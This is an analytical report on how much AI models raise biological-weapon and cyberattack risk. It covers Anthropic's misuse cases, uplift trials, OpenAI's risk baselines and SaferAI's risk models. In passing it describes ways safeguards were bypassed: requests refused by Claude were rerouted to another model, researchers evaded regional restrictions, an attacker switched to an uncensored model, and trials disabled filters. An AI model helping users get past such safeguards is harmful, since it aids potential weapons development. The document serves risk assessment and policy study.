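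Relying on a single case can also mislead. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how the group became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers around the world. But Aum had strange beliefs, poor management and a lot of money, so it is an uncertain guide to what a more competent group or a poorer one could do.

### Five research projects that used Claude

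In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and said it wasn't claiming they intended harm.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Reason for concern | Possible peaceful purpose |
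|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Refused to help with a grant application, but later edited research papers | The work could make the virus more dangerous, and a military institute was to carry it out | Vaccines and treatments |
| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning and data analysis, mostly at a clerical level | The work could produce a virus with greater pandemic potential | Spotting dangerous natural strains early |
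| The virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The findings could also help someone strengthen a virus | Understanding how to weaken a virus |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Some of the molecules could paralyse people | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Toxins | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | The researcher asked for vague descriptions of what the work involved | New medicines |

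Most of these purposes could be genuine, and the same experiments could still help a weapons programme. Even the scientists may not know that their work serves one. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet programme whose leaders let most of its thousands of researchers believe they were doing basic or defensive science.

The scientists' efforts to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions are also ambiguous. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, says these efforts might indicate a desire for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists in a blocked country might just want the best tools for their careers. Koblentz adds that military institutes study diseases that threaten their own troops. To judge a project's purpose, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and whether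 the country had an active weapons programme. Conversations with a chatbot contain little of this information.

Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as evidence that Claude is making biological attacks more likely. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

All five cases involved working scientists, who could probably have continued without Claude, though more slowly. In the first case, the developer of the platform that gave researchers access to Claude changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's model. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether AI could enable an unskilled group to do something new. They are more relevant to the kind of danger that the anthrax letters represented, because each such project can increase the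 number of people with advanced skills and access to dangerous material.

### MI5's warning

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons. He said AI could "change the stakes", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he also said this danger had not yet materialised. One worry was that relatively unsophisticated attackers might become more capable if governments failed to limit the technology effectively.

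MI5 sees intelligence that the public doesn't, but press reports of the speech mention no biological plot involving AI. The warning is consistent with the cases MI5 has caught, because people planning attacks can already use AI for familiar methods but can't yet do what could cause the most harm.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or would within two or three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would make such weapons accessible to less skilled groups and states.

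After the attacks of 2001, several prominent officials and scholars expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with biological or similar weapons within five or ten years. No biological attack on that scale followed. Their mistake is a reason to distrust forecasts that confidently give a date, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the earlier forecasts concerned attackers who still had to find human experts willing to help them.

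## Laboratory trials that compare AI with the internet

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to learn from past cases whether AI makes them easier, so researchers have turned to experiments. In an uplift trial, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. The control group uses a baseline, usually the internet, and the other group also gets AI. Because the assignment is random, the groups in a large trial should be about equally able, so any clear difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

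Few companies run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks chosen to resemble the work of making a virus, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task.

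The 76 people in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but couldn't post questions or send messages. The other 77 had the same access and could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was on a task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without. People with AI also got further through the tasks before getting stuck. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

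Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes in total, chance could easily have determined which group did better. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have looked slightly helpful. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

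Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that 150 participants would have been enough to detect. Given the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. For completing all three core tasks, rather than a single task, the same model gave an estimate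 of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give most novices the skills to do this work within eight weeks, but it does little to show that the models made no difference.

Most forecasters had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 people, taken before the results were known:

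| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of both results, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI would double it. If AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.42, as estimated, the virologists were more wrong about the novices' ability than about how much AI would help.

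### Bigger effects on paper

AI makes a much larger difference when the work consists of answering questions or writing code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe the people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio:

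odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share of correct answers with AI and p₀ the share without. The interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. That is still well above the 1.42 from Active Site's laboratory, and both studies used models from around the same time.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

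The study had few participants. Ten people did most of the question-answering, switching between working with and without AI from one task to the next, and another 47 did the programming, usually one task each. In the one set of problems where AI didn't help, both groups had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues think this removed AI's advantage, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

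A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory involved practical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people had finished in the AI group and either two or three in the control group, as the paper's figures are inconsistent. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group had more help than the internet alone.

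The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also said that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this finding is harder to interpret because some of Active Site's novices succeeded without AI.

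### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

One explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. Someone who lacks it may be unable to carry out a procedure even when a model describes it perfectly.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offered another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, where the models ought to have been most useful.

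In the AI group, 60 people got as far as asking for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill seem like the main problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong option in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) originally.

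If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed this task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did complete it. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They conclude that trials of newer models could find greater uplift. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low if wrong advice was a major obstacle in 2025 and the models have since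 stopped giving it.

Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. How long a lack of it would hold back a determined person is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean two different things. One is basic laboratory skill, which takes weeks or months to learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. The other is expert judgement, such as working out why something new has gone wrong, which takes years. They accept that judgement is a real barrier but argue that some forms of misuse may not require it.

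Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Active Site results are hard to reconcile with that claim if the users are novices with only eight weeks. Anthropic says a large gap remains between having even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out. Working scientists seem to notice this gap too. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

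The trial gives some support to Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group completed a task that experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But Aum Shinrikyo had several years and still failed, although its leaders had scientific degrees. Lack of basic skills is therefore probably a weak barrier for anyone with time to practise, while lack of judgement may be a strong one. An eight-week trial with novices can't show how far AI replaces judgement, because most of them never got far enough to need it.

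### Is the internet the next-best option?

An attacker without AI wouldn't have to work like Active Site's control group. They could post a question under a false pretext, pay somebody for advice or take a course. They could also use an older AI model or an open-weight one. Each of these makes a possible control group, and each answers a different question. The numbers below are invented:

| What the control group has | Question the trial answers | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
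|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | What does the model add for someone working alone with no other AI? | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Internet and an open-weight model | What does it add to AI that anyone can already download? | 24% | 30% | 6 points |
| Internet and a human adviser, whom the model replaces in the other group | Can it stand in for an adviser? | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Internet and a human adviser, in both groups | What does it add for someone who already has advice? | 22% | 36% | 14 points |
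| Internet and a training course, in both groups | What does it add for someone who has time to learn first? | 28% | 38% | 10 points |

The same model gives an uplift of 6 to 20 points, depending on the comparison. No single figure applies to every attacker, because attackers have different alternatives. Someone who is afraid to tell anyone about a plan has no adviser, so a fair comparison for them is the internet alone or the internet with an open-weight model. A group that includes a trained biologist is closer to the fourth row.

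Active Site had a good reason for blocking all contact with other people. If some participants had found a helpful expert online and others hadn't, the effect of AI would have been harder to see. But researchers can allow both groups the same outside help and still measure what AI adds, if they have enough participants to handle the extra variation.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for a control group of 10 people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but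 nobody produced a complete protocol.

An earlier group had made 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model. Groups using the new model therefore made 2.3 fewer errors than with one predecessor and 1.3 fewer than with the other. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to fit in its 16 hours, and with groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance. What companies' policies say about the choice of baseline matters because a company that reported only one of these comparisons could make the new model look much more or much less dangerous.

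The AI group also needs to be realistic. Active Site switched off the safety filters, so its trial measures what people could do if they got past them. Getting past them may not be hard, since about 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. But a real attacker who failed to do so would have to use a different model, and might get worse advice.

### Novices or experts?

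Some biosecurity researchers think trials should focus on people with scientific training. Trained people know what to ask and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can succeed, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for a year or more. Aum's scientific leaders had scientific training, as did the man whom the US Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

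The usual reply is that there are far more novices. The number of extra successful attacks in a year depends on three things:

extra attacks = people in the group × share who would try × rise in their chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million in every group would try in a given year:

| Group | People | Would try | Rise in chance of success | Extra attacks a year |
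|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 million | 100 | 0.01 points | 0.01 |
| Some training | 5 million | 5 | 1 point | 0.05 |
| Experts | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 points | 0.01 |

Here there are a thousand novices for every expert, so an expert's gain has to be a thousand times a novice's to matter equally. People between the two add the most danger, and Active Site's trial left them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, argues that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this on only one task, and nobody in their trial had much experience.

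Experts may also gain less from AI than the argument for testing them assumes, because they can already do more without it. Anthropic found that specialists could write largely feasible plans for a catastrophic attack, while PhD-level biologists from other fields couldn't, even with Mythos Preview. Several experts who tested the model thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

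Expert trials are hard to run well. Writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, says that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may be unequal from the start. Researchers can address this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without, in random order, but they then need two equally difficult tasks.

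For now, judgements about how much AI helps experts rest on tests with few participants. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its newer model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agreed that this version probably fell short too. But it noted that the testing may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had reported no independent check.

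Testing both novices and experts would be better than choosing between them. Novice trials can show whether the number of capable people is about to grow very quickly, and expert trials may give an earlier warning. But if there is money for only one more large trial, people with a year or two of laboratory training look like the best choice. More of them would finish the tasks than participants in Active Site's trial did, which would make an effect of AI easier to detect.

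### Would anyone choose this route?

Participants in these trials worked on tasks that researchers assigned. Most were paid by the hour, none broke the law, and those in the laboratory trials didn't have to find their own equipment. The trials can therefore estimate how much AI raises the chance of success for somebody who tries, but not how many people would try. Most terrorists have so far preferred guns and bombs, so the same measured uplift could lead to no new attacks or to several, depending on how many people have mass death as their only goal.

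Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate included laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would do little to increase. Even so, the forecasters evidently thought that a novice would need much more than skill to cause a disaster.

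People also decide whether to try based on what they believe AI can do, which may differ from what it can do. During the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. An attacker who had read about AI and bioweapons but never used a model for laboratory work might make the same mistake as the internet group. Attempts could then increase before AI had made success much more likely, and some would fail in ways the police could notice.

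In computer crime, researchers can compare a trial's results with what attackers do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. If such a trial found a large uplift and forum members still preferred ready-made scripts, researchers could see that attackers were leaving an available capability unused. They can't make that comparison for biological weapons because there have been too few attempts.

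## What AI developers measure added risk against

Developers have to decide how to release an AI model before anyone knows how attackers will respond to it. To estimate how much risk the model adds, they need something to compare it with. They can use the tools of a past year or the tools attackers have today, or they can count only the harm that nobody could do without AI. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which comparison they choose.

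Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what existing alternatives make possible. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models, which some people feared would help criminals and terrorists. They argued that researchers should compare these models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. They concluded that existing studies couldn't show how much risk open models added.

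Others have since used the term for different comparisons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, uses it in a section on what to do when a rival releases a dangerous model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the risk AI adds compared with a world in which attackers don't have AI. A new model no better than its rivals could add a lot of risk compared with that world, but almost none compared with the rivals.

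### Counting the next-best option

For a single attacker, the calculation is

added harm = expected harm with the new model − expected harm of the next-best option

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would otherwise cause expected harm of 10, and switches to a method using the new model that causes 12. The model adds 2. If the attacker would otherwise do nothing, it adds the full 12. A population contains both kinds of attacker, along with people who ignore the model and carry on as before:

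| Attackers | Number | Harm each would otherwise cause | Harm each causes after the release | Total added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from another method | 60 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Would otherwise not attack | 10 | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| Keep their old method | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | | | 240 |

Attacks that use the model cause 840 units of harm, but the model adds 240 of them. Counting all the harm from attacks that involve AI, as the FBI does for fraud, would overstate the model's effect by a factor of 3.5. Assuming that all 70 users had another method would give an added harm of 140, which is too low because ten of them would not attack without the model. Those ten are a seventh of the users but account for half the added harm.

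A new method can also reduce harm, because attackers choose methods for their own gain and not for the damage caused. If a criminal switches from a method that causes 10 units of harm to a more profitable one that causes 8, the new method's added harm is −2 units.

The hardest number to find is how many people would attack with AI's help but not without it. Such people seem to be a minority in cybercrime, where most known attackers used AI for things they could already do, but they matter most with biological weapons.

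The next-best option may be another AI model. Suppose someone would do nothing without AI, but would cause expected harm of 9 with a free model and 12 with a new one. The new model adds 12 compared with having no AI, but only 3 compared with the free model. The 12 is a better guide to how much protection society needs against AI misuse, while the 3 better reflects what the new model's developer would achieve by withholding it.

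### A past year, today's tools or something new

OpenAI's policies contain all three kinds of comparison. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold, and needs strong safeguards before release, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI compares the model with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out, so nearly everything chatbots have added since then counts towards the threshold.

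OpenAI's policy uses 2024 as the comparison year for AI that speeds up AI research but gives no year for its cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches that threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and "existing" could refer to April 2025, when OpenAI published the policy, or to the day of the test. If attackers overcame a bottleneck between those dates with another company's AI, the choice of date could determine whether a new model crossed the threshold.

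OpenAI also has a test for which dangers the policy should track most closely. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning people couldn't cause it using existing tools without advanced AI. OpenAI says that Meta's safety policy partly inspired its criteria.

The "net new" test is easier to pass than its name suggests, because an outcome also counts as new if existing tools couldn't achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Skilled people have long been able to break into company networks, but doing so for $168 without their help could pass this part of the test. The baseline date is also unclear, since OpenAI asks what people can "currently" do but gives the tools of 2021 as its example.

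This test concerns what attackers could do, not what they would choose to do. Suppose a cheap and very harmful attack was possible in 2021, but nobody had thought of using it. If AI made attackers aware of it, the added harm could be large even though the attack had already been possible.

For its biology threshold, OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which probably describes somebody better prepared than most of Active Site's volunteers. A trial in which complete beginners fail therefore can't show that a model is below the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, also points out that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach the threshold. In the last section's invented population of 5 million people with some training, that could mean 500 people or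 all 5 million.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, measures added risk against both current resources and the tools of 2021. A model belongs in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and in the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Because search engines now provide AI-written answers, a model could fit both tiers by being only slightly better than today's search engines but far better than those of 2021.

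The same document covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model may contribute to deaths without increasing their number, as when a group uses a chatbot to plan a bombing that the group would have carried out anyway.

OpenAI may soon change its comparison points. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

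### How small steps add up

Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a large increase. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that adds more than 25% to the danger its predecessor posed. Ten releases that each add 10% would all pass, but together they would multiply the danger by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the company compared every model with the one it started from, the third release would fail, because 1.1³ is about 1.33.

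Frequent releases make this problem worse. If the company reached the same total in four equal steps, each step would add about 27% and fail the test. A company can therefore pass by releasing models more often, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit. Two companies that each compared their newest model with the other's would have the same problem.

In Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, Mythos Preview's apparent advantage depended on which older model it was compared with. Anthropic also tested people who had only the internet. Including such a group in every trial would make it easier to see the total change over several releases.

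A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because it counts harm that is already possible without a new model as risk added by that model. Suppose the danger was 10 in 2021, free models have since raised it to 24, and a new model would raise it to 25. The total increase since 2021 would be 15, but withholding the new model would prevent only 1 of that. Strict safeguards might inconvenience many honest users for very little benefit.

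A baseline from a past year also becomes harder to reproduce over time, because researchers can block some AI-written pages but can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

Companies that each measure their model's added risk only against the tools already available can underestimate the risk they create together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the danger is 10 if neither releases its model, 25 if one does and 26 if both do. Once both have, either company could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the danger by only 1, but withdrawing both would reduce it by 16.

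This is a good reason for governments, which can make rules for every company, to keep a fixed baseline. A single company deciding about one model also needs to know what attackers could use instead. Publishing both comparisons would make it harder for a company to pick the one that makes its model look safer.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival doesn't have them

OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model could help novices make biological weapons, but the baseline matters less once a model has crossed the threshold. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are strong enough, it also considers similar current models from other developers and how well protected they are.

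OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to support that claim.

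The attacker in Cisco's logs switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, which is some evidence for the reasoning behind this clause. But two models can both be above the High threshold and still differ a lot. In the earlier example, expected harm per attacker was 9 with the free model and 12 with the new one, so blocking misuse of the new model would still prevent 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop it from relaxing safeguards in such a case if it can measure the difference, but trials with about ten people per group are unlikely to measure it well.

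OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor keeps it from becoming the least careful company, but safeguards could still weaken across the industry. Suppose several companies block 90% of misuse and a new competitor blocks only 40%. If the established companies all had a clause like OpenAI's and used it, each could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the competitor. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would restore its safeguards if the competitor later improved.

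### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, object that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do but don't measure the resulting risk. They cite the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In December 2025 they proposed a method for estimating the harm itself:

1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
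2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measures of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty in a computer simulation.

The central formula is

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

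An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step. In an invented example, an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, so it succeeds 4% of the time. If 100 groups each make five attempts a year and each success does $100,000 of damage, the annual harm is $2 million. If AI raises the chance of completing the last step to 30%, attacks succeed 6% of the time and the annual harm rises to $3 million.

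The baseline in step 3 comes from past attack rates, case studies and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the result comes from only one person.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to computer crime. Much of its baseline data came from the previous two or three years, and the researchers believed that attackers had not yet widely adopted AI in that period. As with OpenAI's comparison year, this baseline will get harder to update, because newer figures include more attackers who use AI. For each new version, researchers will have to estimate how successful those attackers would have been without AI.

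### Nine models of cyberattacks

The study covers nine scenarios. Skill runs from 1, for amateurs, to 5, for the most capable states.

| Skill | Target | Attack | Estimated change in harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-rich organisations | Phishing and email fraud | Largest increase |
| 2 | Data-rich organisations | Data theft using bought passwords | Increase |
| 2 | Data-rich organisations | Stealing login details to sell | Increase |
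| 3 | Data-rich organisations | Overloading online services | Increase |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware with data theft | Increase |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware with data theft | Decrease |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| 5 | Governments, defence and communications | Espionage | Decrease |

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model simulating five different experts.

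In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The method is therefore weakest at estimating how many people would attack.

The two decreases are hard to believe. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead or hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered some averages for purely statistical reasons. But by November 2025, a suspected state group was already using an AI agent for whole stages of its attacks, which suggests it found AI helpful.

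The researchers warn against using their figures to make decisions. The late-2025 estimates are also out of date, since AI models have become much better at hacking. A second set of estimates, for AI that can complete every task in the study's two hacking tests, shows much more harm. They assume that attackers can use all of the model's abilities, so effective safeguards would reduce the estimated harm.

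### Can attackers change their minds?

In SaferAI's method, the number of attackers changes with AI only if experts predict that it will. The experts estimate the number separately for each level of AI ability, and the researchers ask them to consider whether AI would attract less skilled people. The model does not automatically add attackers when attacks become more profitable, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more of them.

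The method also doesn't subtract the harm those new attackers would otherwise have done. In the example above, AI raised the annual harm from $2 million to $3 million. Suppose the higher success rate also attracts 50 more groups, which raises the harm to $4.5 million. If each new group gives up another crime that did $20,000 of damage a year, that removes $1 million of harm, so AI has added $1.5 million overall. The estimate would be $1 million if we ignored the new groups, and $2.5 million if we counted them but ignored the crimes they gave up.

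Attackers can choose between techniques within a scenario. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing a step, with chances of success of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44%

But the method has no way to move attackers from one scenario to another. If 40 groups gave up email fraud for ransomware, experts might add them to the ransomware model without taking them out of the fraud model. Adding the two results would then count those groups twice.

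The researchers looked for signs that AI would lead attackers to bigger targets by comparing small and large companies, and small and large infrastructure sites. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers grew for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. For infrastructure, it grew more for large sites than for small ones. The comparisons show which targets the experts expected to draw more attackers, but not where those attackers would come from.

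Unused methods are an even bigger difficulty, because the researchers preferred scenarios that were already common. A method that nobody uses today has a baseline of zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The researchers accept that such cases need a different approach, but argue that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for computer crime, but not for biological weapons, where the main concern is an attack that has never happened.

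### Replies to critics

Critics have asked why experts don't estimate the total damage directly, since they might then account for effects the formula leaves out. SaferAI's researchers replied that narrow questions are easier to answer. A detailed model also shows which part of an attack contributes most to the harm, so defenders know where to concentrate.

One critic also argued that attacks could increase rapidly once they became profitable enough, and that defenders would respond if their losses grew. The researchers agreed that their models don't capture either effect well. They could add mathematical links between the quantities, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might make the results worse. They also weren't convinced that asking experts about total damage would work better, because each expert might imagine a different scenario. They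 would like to try both approaches and use the overall estimates to check the detailed ones.

The critic's point about profit is serious because a small improvement in a method can make adoption jump, as in the ransomware example with imitation. An expert who didn't know how close attackers were to switching could miss such a jump, whether asked about the number of attackers or the total damage. It would be more useful to ask what attackers earn now and how much better a new method would have to be before they switched. Interviews with former criminals, such as those from the scam compounds, could provide some answers.

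The models make predictions that researchers can test. Murray and colleagues say that one model predicts the average ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks involving both data theft and encryption once AI can do everything in one of the hacking tests. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Even if the rise appears, researchers may struggle to show that AI caused it, because AI models and attackers' behaviour are both changing quickly.
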